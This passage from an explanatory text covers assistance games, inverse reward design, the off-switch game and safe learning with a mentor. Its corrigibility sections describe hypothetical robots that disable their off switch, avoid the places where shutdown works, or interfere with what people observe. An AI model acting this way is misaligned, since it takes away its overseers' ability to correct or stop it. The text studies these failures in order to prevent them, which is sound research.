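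People seem to pay more attention to questions about what to do. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. This fits with Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which found that in about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of those about how to do it.

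## Acting while the goal is still uncertain

Nobody can answer every question an agent might have, so the agent often has to act while several goals remain possible. It can be designed to infer a goal from the evidence first and then optimise it, or to keep learning while it acts and take into account what it may still find out.

### Picking one goal or averaging over several

In the room with the bookcase, the robot can cross the rug or take a 12-step detour. It assigns equal probability to w = 3 and w = 10. Crossing has a return of −10 if w = 3 and −24 if w = 10, which averages −17. The detour has a return of −12 either way, so the robot takes it.

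The detour is the better choice until the probability of w = 10 falls below one seventh. A robot that optimised only for the most probable goal would start crossing as soon as that probability fell below one half. At 0.4, for example, it would cross even though crossing has an expected return of −15.6.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proved in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that an agent that can learn nothing more about the reward function should plan for the average one. The average w here is 6.5, which gives crossing a return of −17. The robot therefore behaves as if it knew that w was 6.5. Its uncertainty affects its behavior only if it can still learn more about w.

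### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put learning and acting into a single model, now usually called an *assistance game*. A human and a robot play it as follows:

1. Chance picks a starting state and a goal θ, using probabilities that both players know. Only the human sees θ.
2. At each step, both players see the state and choose an action.
3. The state, the two actions and θ determine one reward, which counts for both players.
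4. The state changes, each player sees what the other did, and the next step begins.

In the rug room, θ is w. The robot always tries to maximise the human's reward, which differs from adopting the human's wishes as its own. A robot that watches people make coffee every morning should learn that they want coffee, but it should not start wanting coffee too.

Since both players benefit from what the robot learns, the human has a reason to teach. In one example, a person makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each, and then a robot makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, a person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that staples are much more valuable and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, those two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot can then learn to make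 50 of each, worth 50.

IRL normally assumes that demonstrators just do the task as well as they can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared these expert demonstrations with ones chosen to teach, using a simulated navigation task with 500 different reward functions. Robots did significantly better after the teaching demonstrations. In one case, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teacher also visited the second-best area. A program gave all the demonstrations, so the test did not measure how well people teach.

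### Planning with a fixed human model

If designers fix a human model, such as the Boltzmann formula, the robot can treat the person as part of the environment. The person's behaviour then depends on θ, which the robot can't see. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the robot's best policy is then the same as solving a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). A POMDP is the standard model for planning when part of the state is hidden, as when a robot doesn't know where it is in a building.

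The robot plans using both its position and its posterior over goals. It scores each action by the reward the action brings and by what the person's response may reveal about the goal. Asking a question is then one more possible action, and its expected return includes its value of information.

Shah and colleagues argued that because this design uses one policy for both learning and acting, useful behaviour such as active learning can emerge without anyone programming it separately (summarised in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024).

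One such behaviour is doing work that suits every candidate goal. If the owner wants a tray of cups taken across the room, the robot can load the tray before it learns anything about w. In a Minecraft building task that Laidlaw and colleagues studied, an assistant can dig a foundation while knowing very little about the planned house, but it needs specific information to add the final decorations.

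The agent can also delay a question until the answer matters. For example, the robot may not have seen yet whether the bookcase is in the way, and may think there is a 50% chance that it is. Learning whether w is 3 or 10 is worth 1 if the bookcase is there and nothing if it isn't. If asking a question carries a penalty of 0.5, the robot gains nothing on average by asking immediately, but gains an average of 0.25 by looking first and asking only if the bookcase is there. A robot that must finish learning before it acts doesn't have this option.

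Sometimes the best action is to wait. If the owner is out but will soon be back to answer, the robot's expected return from waiting is −11 minus the penalty for the delay. Waiting is better than taking the detour if that penalty is below 1.

### Caution about what a designer left out

A designer can also leave the agent unsure by writing a reward function that omits something. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about the true one, on the assumption that it led to good behaviour where the designer tested it:

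P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training)

If the household robot's designer tested it in a room without a rug, the written reward might be −1 per step, with no mention of rugs. Every value of w would have produced the same behaviour in that room. The written reward is therefore equally likely under w = 0 and w = 3, so the robot should keep its even odds between them. A robot that took the reward literally would act as if w were 0.

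A risky action may still score best under the average reward function, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined this inference with worst-case planning. Their robot samples reward functions from its posterior and chooses the behaviour whose lowest return across the sample is highest. With w = 3 and w = 10 in the sample, the lowest return is −24 for crossing and −12 for the detour. The robot would take the detour even if w = 10 had a probability of only 1%, although crossing would then be better by 1.86 on average.

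They tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer's reward told the robot to reach a target and prefer dirt to grass, and the training map contained no lava. On test maps with 5% lava, a robot that took the reward literally could drive through the lava, while the cautious robot reliably avoided lava when it could recognise it as a separate terrain. The cautious robot also avoided lava when it had only 50 raw sensor readings per square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. Working from labels also made it harder for the cautious robot to infer which rewards were still possible.

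Worst-case planning needs a point of comparison, because changing how rewards are measured can change which option looks safest. If the designers score standing still as 0 under every candidate reward, the robot moves only when moving is better under all of them, so it stays put when it is very unsure. In these tests, comparing with typical behaviour on the training map worked best, perhaps because the test maps were similar.

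The method avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so a robot that had never seen a giant pot of gold would steer around one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer further questions will be necessary.

### Why an unsure agent lets itself be stopped

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it usually can't achieve the goal afterwards. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues examine whether uncertainty about its goal can make an agent corrigible. In the game, a robot can act immediately and bypass the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

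In the room with the bookcase, the robot might propose crossing the rug. We assume that being switched off has a value of 0 and leaves the owner as well off as the detour would. Crossing is worth 2 if w = 3 and −12 if w = 10. The table shows the expected value of each option, including waiting for an owner who makes the wrong choice 10% of the time.

| Probability of w = 10 | Cross without waiting | Wait for an owner who never errs | Wait for an owner who errs 10% of the time |
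|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 1.86 | 1.98 | 1.77 |
| 0% | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |

An owner who never errs stops the robot only when crossing would be bad, so the robot loses nothing by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the action could turn out either good or bad, waiting is strictly better than the robot's next-best option by

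the smaller of: P(good) × average gain when good, and P(bad) × average loss when bad

At a 10% probability of w = 10, these are 1.8 and 1.2, so the robot gains 1.2 by waiting. This result depends on the robot treating the owner's decision as evidence about w. If the robot thought the switch worked at random, it would learn nothing about w from being switched off and would have no reason to wait.

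In the last two rows, the robot should ignore an owner who errs 10% of the time. This can be reasonable, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child turn it off.

In simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty about the goal matched what the evidence justified, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less able to choose a good action to propose. It did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from.

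### When the reason to defer disappears

As the table shows, the benefit of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes surer of w. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) notes the same weakness when a robot is too certain of what a person wants and regards that person as irrational. Critics of this approach call a more general version of the problem *fully updated deference*. An agent that defers because it expects to learn from people loses that reason once it has learned everything it can from them, even if it is still unsure of the goal.

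A robot has less reason to leave its off switch working if it can learn its goal from something other than its owner's decision to switch it off. Suppose the owner sometimes makes mistakes, and the robot could disable the switch and then find out the goal from the owner's old messages. It could expect a better result from doing that than from waiting for the owner to decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in *The Off-Switch Game*, where the human's decision is the only source of information about the goal.

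One reply to the first objection is that designers should make the robot's confidence match its evidence. If the robot is right to be confident, acting on what it knows serves the owner. But the owner most needs the off switch when the robot is wrongly confident, and then the robot's estimate of the benefit of waiting is wrong too.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. A robot with this error values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the human says. The error and θ = 1 coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. The human can gain at most 2 from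 any game, so the expected value is negative.

An off switch doesn't help if the robot can choose to ignore it. If the programmers make obedience to the switch automatic, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot will avoid the places where the switch works if it can. Carey also considers giving the robot a reward for shutting down equal to what it would otherwise expect to receive. This works if avoiding the switch carries a small penalty, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small benefit.

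Leaving the right goal out of the robot's candidates can have the same effect as a wrong sign. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) proves that the robot it models will disobey even a person's first order if none of its candidate goals makes that order the best action. The paper proposes that the robot obey orders for a trial period and keep obeying afterward if it predicted them badly. Carey points out that this test can fail. A robot that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action could predict every order perfectly, then always carry out the bad one.

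An assistant can also do harm when its model of the person is wrong. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates people who are still learning what they like. In these simulations, an assistant that ignored this learning could leave people worse off than having no assistant. *Observation Interference* (2024) studies people who see only part of what is happening. If their choices follow the Boltzmann model, the assistant can have an incentive to interfere with what they see.

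Even a perfectly rational person may not be enough. In an example from Garber and colleagues, an assistant has code for deleting files. The owner knows whether the computer runs an old or new operating system, and the assistant knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Owner's system | Value of running code for the old system | Value of running code for the new system |
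|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the owner should refuse if they have the old system and agree if they have the new one, for an average value of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-system code without asking and waits only when it has new-system code, but the owner can then no longer stop the assistant in every case. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often.

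Deference is safe under some conditions. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to what a rational person knows. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game shuts down when it should if a different set of conditions holds, including that the agent knows what the human has observed and that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. Designers would have to check such conditions in each case.

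Carey proposes a small module, separate from the rest of the agent, that detects shutdown commands and overrides the agent's actions. Programmers could verify this module even if they couldn't verify the agent's whole model of human goals. The agent would also need a reason to leave the module in place, and Carey thinks such a design is feasible within an assistance game.

Other critics question whether the human knows θ. *learning known information when the information is not*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that people have many partial preferences, each clear only in familiar situations, and that any "true" reward function has to be constructed from them. *The Specification Trap* makes a similar objection, though it grants that assistance games handle uncertainty better than other approaches. Asking the human more questions would not fully resolve either objection, because the human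 might not have an answer until asked.

### Treating an action as a signal

A robot can also become impossible to correct even when its programming has no errors. In an example from the block-building task in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, two blocks are already stacked, and the human will add one more, followed by the robot. One target shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top.

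The robot first assumes that the person acts as if working alone. A person who wants the first shape must place a side block. A person who wants the second could equally well place either block first. If the robot's prior for the first shape is b, seeing a side block raises it to

2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, this is only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the second shape. It would also have completed the second shape if the person had started with a top block. Whenever b is below one third, a person who wants the first shape can't get it. Assuming a more rational person doesn't help, because both people are already acting perfectly rationally.

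A *pragmatic* robot instead assumes that the person is trying to help it understand. Someone who wanted the second shape would start with a top block, because that leaves no doubt about the goal. If the person starts with a side block, the robot therefore concludes that they want the first shape, whatever the prior was. It completes the right shape, and the person is no worse off for having signalled.

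The paper proves that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy if every goal has its own signal and no signal requires giving up any reward. The robot can check these conditions about as quickly as it could plan for a known goal. When they hold, the robot avoids the long planning over possible beliefs that makes most assistance games hard.

The paper argues that pragmatic robots at least give people more control, because they respond more to what people do. This is a reply to earlier critics, who worried that such robots would do badly with people who aren't trying to teach. The added control is a drawback when someone acts without thinking. If 99% of people want the second shape and one of them happens to start with a side block, a fully pragmatic robot will build the first shape. These results come from calculations with two shapes, so how often real people would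 send the wrong signal still has to be tested.

### Finding a good strategy in larger tasks

Most assistance games don't have such convenient signals, and the number of possible strategies grows very quickly with the number of goals and actions. With 10 goals and 4 actions for each player, there are over 268 million possible pairs of rules, one for how the human acts given each goal and one for how the assistant responds to each human action.

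In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) gave the first efficient learning methods with a performance guarantee for repeated games of this kind. The human's goal may change from round to round, and the assistant sees the human's action and the resulting reward but not the goal. If the human also follows a learning algorithm, the two earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of rules would earn, minus a shortfall per round that shrinks towards zero as they play more rounds. The researchers also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal.

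These limits apply to the hardest games, and Laidlaw and colleagues showed that an assistant can do well in a large game whose goals have some structure. Their assistant helped build houses in a version of Minecraft where only the human could see the plan. The space measured 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there were over 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Each correct change to a block earned 1 point, and each incorrect change lost 1.

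The first attempt used PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it earns. An assistant trained this way could build a house when it knew the plan, but it barely helped when it didn't. The reward signal was noisy because the shared reward also depended on what the human did, and because a sensible guess about the plan could still be wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing or breaking blocks usually lost reward, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

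*AssistanceZero* separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by searching through possible moves. One neural network makes four predictions from what has happened so far:

- which type of block belongs at each location
- what the human will do next
- which actions look promising for the assistant
- how much reward is still to come

The first two let the assistant simulate the results of its actions even though it can't see the plan. It searches through these simulations to choose an action, and the network then trains on the search results and on what actually happened. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on new houses with a simulated human:

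| Assistant | Share of the house built by the assistant | Human building actions | Share of the house completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 | 70.8% |
| PPO, basic version | 0.0% | 203 | 71.6% |
| PPO, best version | 7.2% | 191 | 74.1% |
| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 | 79.8% |

After training, the assistant did equally well without searching, so its advantage over PPO came from better training rather than extra computation during the task. The best version of PPO counted only the reward from the assistant's own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because an assistant might stop the human from working in order to do the work itself.

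They also compared eight human models, using recordings of five people building houses. Two models learned to maximise reward, one of them through an approximation of Boltzmann rationality. Three used behavioural cloning to imitate people's actions, and three combined cloning with planning. The table gives results for four of the eight models. Lower prediction error is better.

| Human model | Error in predicting people who built alone | Share of the house built in 10 minutes |
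|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser trained with PPO (approximately Boltzmann-rational) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward maximiser trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 41% |
| Clone with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward maximisers worked much faster than people and predicted their actions poorly. The clone predicted people best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. Adding planning brought its speed close to people's and made its predictions only slightly worse. Combined models like this one also produced the best assistants overall, judged by how well each assistant worked with the other human models.

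In the final test, real people built the same house alone and with each of three assistants, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when they worked alone. Some were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a person broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed other misplaced blocks itself.

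The comparison did not include a full RLHF system, because people would find it hard to judge single moves such as a step to the left. Laidlaw and colleagues propose applying their approach to language models, with chat messages as the actions. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions. It would also gain less from misleading the user, because the judge would know the real task.

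## What trial and error can and cannot do instead

Every method described so far relies on people for evidence about the goal. An agent that learns by trial and error to raise a score needs much less from them, and in some fields such agents have performed well above the best humans. How far trial and error can replace human evidence depends on what it reveals, how many attempts it takes, what happens when an attempt fails, and what sets the standard for success.

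### What practice can reveal

Suppose the rug room has a gap behind the sofa that the owner has never noticed. The robot can get through it to the far side in 5 steps without touching the rug. No demonstration would include this route, but a robot that tried out routes for an afternoon would find it.

Exploration can reduce how much return a robot loses by not knowing its goal, even when it teaches the robot nothing about that goal. Finding the gap gives the robot no evidence about w, so the odds between w = 0 and w = 3 are still even, and the robot goes through the gap for a return of −5. If it knew w, it would cross the rug for −4 when w = 0 and use the gap for −5 when w = 3, an average of −4.5. Knowing w would therefore raise its average return by 0.5, compared with 1 before it found the gap.

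An agent can learn the goal itself through trial and error only where there is a way to score success, such as the rules of Go or a proof checker in mathematics.

### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think agents should get most of their training from practice. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitation can make an agent competent but is unlikely to make it much better than people. In mathematics, coding and science, they say, AI systems have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could still improve a strong agent, and that data cannot include theorems and technologies that people have yet to discover.

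Silver and Sutton argue that an agent trained on human ratings can't discover a strategy that its raters undervalue, because raters usually judge an action before its consequences are known. They call this prejudgement. Similarly, an agent trained only on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago might have used Newton's laws. People got past each of these stages by testing ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton think agents must do the same.

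They therefore want *grounded rewards*, signals that measure the consequences of an action. A health assistant could use resting heart rate and sleep, a tutor could use exam results, and a system that designs materials could use measured strength. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by reporting that a cake they ate tasted good. An expert who approves the recipe is instead predicting how the cake will taste.

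This still leaves the question of which signals to reward. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that chooses and combines them to suit a goal such as "improve my fitness", with the user's satisfaction as feedback on the choice. People would not need to judge each action, and a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of practice. In the rug room, the signals might be the number of steps, the dirt left on the pile and the owner's complaints. The robot would still have to learn from the owner how much dirt should count against one step, which is the same unknown as w in another form.

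Silver and Sutton's best historical evidence for trial and error is the game of Go. In 2017, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which started with the rules and no human games. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. For comparison, the DeepMind team also trained a network on human games, which was better at predicting experts' moves but worse at winning. Silver and Sutton add that a successor, AlphaZero, found new strategies that changed how people play. They concede that such agents did not progress from simulated tasks with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones.

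### Evidence from computer-checked mathematics

Outside games, mathematics is now the clearest case of learning by trial and error against a score. In the programming language Lean, a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. An agent can try millions of proofs and learn from the ones that pass.

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how Google DeepMind trained one such agent, AlphaProof:

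1. A network learned to predict about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text.
2. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 proof steps from a library of human-written Lean proofs.
3. A language model translated about 1 million problems into some 80 million formal statements, and the agent tried to prove or disprove them. It lost 1 point for each step, so shorter proofs scored higher.

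The agent gained most of its ability in the third stage, and its success on unseen problems rose throughout. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together with a geometry program, it scored at the level of a silver medallist. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that by April 2026 two other systems had each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates.

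AI systems have since settled questions that no person had. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, which resolved one of the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a Lean version of the proof. A month later, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

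These results show that agents can go beyond existing human knowledge where a program can check their work. They are weaker evidence that agents can do without human data, because OpenAI has published little about how it trained the model. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which OpenAI published with the October release, covers the computing used and summarises the model's reasoning on ten problems, but does not describe its training. For example, it is unclear whether the model trained on sessions in which the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster used OpenAI's coding tool to work on a related problem. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying that he asked OpenAI about this and got no answer. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports the company as saying that its agents had not accessed the researchers'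 private data, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use had helped improve its models, though nothing public shows that it did.

The details of AlphaProof's training are public, and its first two stages used human work. Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to use reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors.

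Even in mathematics, the score covers only part of what people want. The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the question a mathematician had in mind. Hubert and colleagues point out that a mistranslated problem is still valid to practise on, so mistranslation hardly matters for training. But it matters a great deal to someone who wants the original question answered. The kernel also doesn't measure whether a result is worth having or whether people can follow the proof. People chose the problems for the October release, and OpenAI has promised better citations and clearer exposition in future releases.

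### Why rare rewards make search long

Suppose an agent has to make 20 choices in a row, each between left and right, and only one sequence opens a door. It gets a reward of 1 if the door opens and 0 otherwise, with no feedback along the way. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences, so an agent that chooses at random needs about a million attempts on average. If it never repeats a failed sequence, it needs about half as many. At one second per choice, a million attempts take about eight months. Each further choice doubles the number of sequences, so a door with 30 choices would take about a billion attempts.

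If someone who knows the sequence opens the door once, the agent can copy the 20 choices instead of searching for them. The demonstration provides 20 bits of information, while the agent's first failed attempt provides about a millionth of a bit, because it rules out only one sequence in a million.

The search is long because the reward is rare. If the agent could see how many choices it got right before its first mistake, it would need only about 11 attempts on average, because it would guess wrong at about 10 of the 20 choices and could fix each mistake on the next attempt.

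Successful systems therefore make rewards less rare. When a Go program plays against itself, one side wins every game, so even a weak program gets a useful signal. AlphaProof has no opponent, so it depends on the head start from human proofs and on varied problems, some of them easy. When it can't solve a hard problem, it can practise on variants of it, including simpler ones. This practice raised its success rate on two sets of competition problems to 15 percentage points above what a long search alone achieved.

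Trial and error can still take many attempts and a lot of computing. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, far more than the trips a household robot will ever make. AlphaProof's main training took about 80,000 days of computing on one of Google's AI chips, or 20 days on 4,000 of them. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem and put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of the results OpenAI released in October took only $100 to $1,000 of computing. These attempts ran on computers, where a failed proof harms nobody and takes little time. Physical attempts are slower, and Silver and Sutton expect drug trials, for example, to remain slow however good the agent is.

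### How inverse reinforcement learning inherits the search

A demonstration shows one way to succeed, but an agent using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) also needs to know where other actions would have led. Without a model of the environment, it has to learn this by exploring.

Most IRL algorithms train a policy for every reward function they try. In an environment like the 20-choice door, each round of training could take a million attempts, so 50 rounds could take 50 million, even though the agent already has a demonstration. In 2023, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues objected that imitating an expert should be easier than reinforcement learning, yet standard IRL repeatedly solves a reinforcement learning problem to do so.

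Swamy and colleagues start the agent's practice from states that the expert visited. Suppose the agent begins in front of the door, with 19 of the 20 choices already made correctly. Guessing at random, it gets the last one right after 2 attempts on average. It then starts one choice earlier, learns that choice in another 2 attempts, and continues back to the beginning. The whole sequence takes about 40 attempts instead of a million. They proved that the saving can be exponential and found that the method also sped up learning considerably on simulated robots.

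The method requires a way to put the agent into a chosen state, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible in the physical world. An agent that always starts from the expert's states also gets little practice at reaching them, so its errors can compound as they do in cloning. Swamy and colleagues reduced this problem by mixing these starts with ordinary ones.

Other work measures how much data IRL needs in general. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli proved in 2023 that if an agent has to estimate every reward function that fits the expert, the number of samples it needs in the worst case grows at least in proportion to

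H³ · S · A · (S + log(1/δ)) / ε²

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the horizon, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted probability of failure. Doubling the horizon requires eight times as many samples, and halving the permitted error requires four times as many. A simple method that samples every action in every state equally often comes close to this limit.

That result assumes a simulator in which the agent can try any action in any state without having to get there first. In 2022, Lindner, Krause and Ramponi gave a method that explores without such a simulator and, in the worst case, needs about as many samples as methods that have one. The number of samples in these results does not grow exponentially with the horizon, but it does grow with the number of states, S. This is consistent with the door example, where S is over two million if every sequence of choices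 leads to a different place.

### When nobody can undo a mistake

Silver and Sutton argue that trial and error can also correct a bad reward function. For example, an agent maximising paperclips could change its reward if people became worried, before it used up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that this is not guaranteed to work. The method also requires that early mistakes leave someone able to correct the reward.

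Most theories of learning make a similar assumption. Suppose an agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. The agent can't afford to ignore either action or to try either one, so no method based only on its own experience can guarantee a good result. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study what becomes possible if the agent can ask a mentor. Each step of their model works as follows:

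1. The agent observes its situation, which n numbers describe.
2. It either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do in that situation.
3. The action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any harm that nobody can repair. The agent never sees this probability.

The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances of avoiding it at each step. A 0.1% risk per step leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps. The usual goal in learning theory is for the average loss per step to shrink towards zero. Plaut and colleagues instead require the total loss to approach zero as the number of steps T grows. They define this loss, called regret, as the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. They also require the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help to approach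 zero, so that the agent becomes self-sufficient.

In general, no method can meet both demands. If the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor approaches zero, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case, where the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor never would.

The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, with one safe action and one slightly risky action in each. The agent can't learn anything about one section from what the mentor does in another. Suppose there are a million sections, and the agent takes 100 million steps but asks only 100,000 questions. It can ask about at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it takes the risky action on about 45% of steps. Even if a risky action has, on average, only a 1 in 4 million chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding one is about 1 in 77,000.

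The agent can succeed if it knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues measure simplicity by the *VC dimension*, which for two actions is the largest number of situations in which the class allows every possible combination of choices. The rule "cross if the rug is thinner than some limit" has a VC dimension of 1, because no limit would make the robot cross the thicker of two rugs and avoid the thinner one. The class in the impossibility proof has an unbounded VC dimension.

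A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations arise with some randomness and don't concentrate too heavily on a few cases. If an adversary can pick each situation exactly, the result holds only if the *Littlestone dimension* is finite, a stricter condition that even the simple rule about rugs doesn't meet.

The algorithm combines two precautions:

1. It gives every policy in the class a weight, asks the mentor at random from time to time, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers.
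2. At each step it draws a policy according to the weights and looks at the action that policy proposes. If the mentor has taken this action in a similar enough situation, the agent takes it too. Otherwise it asks.

The first precaution limits how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the second limits how dangerous each departure can be. If the agent departs 20 times and each departure adds a risk of at most 0.1%, the total added risk is at most 2%. As T grows, the algorithm tightens its standard of similarity so that this total approaches zero. Plaut and colleagues conclude that an agent that can learn a class of policies when catastrophe is impossible can also learn it when catastrophe is possible, provided it can ask for help.

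### What local generalisation demands

The second precaution works only if similar situations call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption *local generalisation*:

| chance of safety from the mentor's action for x − chance of safety in x from the mentor's action for x′ | ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Here x is the agent's situation, x′ is one it has asked about, the vertical bars mean the distance between them, and L is a fixed number. If the agent uses the answer from a nearby x′, the added risk is at most L times that distance.

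This requires the agent to have a very good measure of distance. Suppose the mentor has shown the household robot that it can roll over a low doorstep. The top of a staircase may look much the same in the robot's camera image, as a dark edge across the floor. If the robot treats the two as similar, it will drive down the stairs without asking, and the guarantee won't apply.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a description that recorded only size would break the assumption, and a better description would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent does not have to know this description or the value of L, but it must know how far its situation is from earlier ones. This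 amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because without it the agent would have to avoid every mistake.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

In the 2024 model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe, and its performance is compared with the mentor's on the same series of situations. The 2025 work extends this to agents that must also earn reward, in tasks where their actions determine what happens next, some moves are irreversible and nobody resets them.

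Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point and comparing their total rewards. If the mentor takes the action that leads to high reward forever and the agent takes the other one, the agent's regret grows with every step. Some earlier definitions compared the two only from the state the agent had reached. Under those definitions, an agent that had ruined everything could still count as successful, because no later action made a difference.

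Plaut and colleagues prove that, with the same kind of algorithm, the agent's average regret per step and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help both approach zero. The proof splits the regret into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states the agent reaches. Both losses stay small if the agent rarely risks an irreversible departure from the mentor's course. They describe this as the first such guarantee for tasks with infinitely many states and irreversible actions.

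The number of questions is still a serious obstacle. It grows in proportion to T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is how many numbers describe a situation. If we ignore the constants and other factors, a task of a million steps gives these shares:

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps on which the agent asks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

Plaut and colleagues show that safe learning of this kind is possible in principle. They say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded demonstrations could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks.

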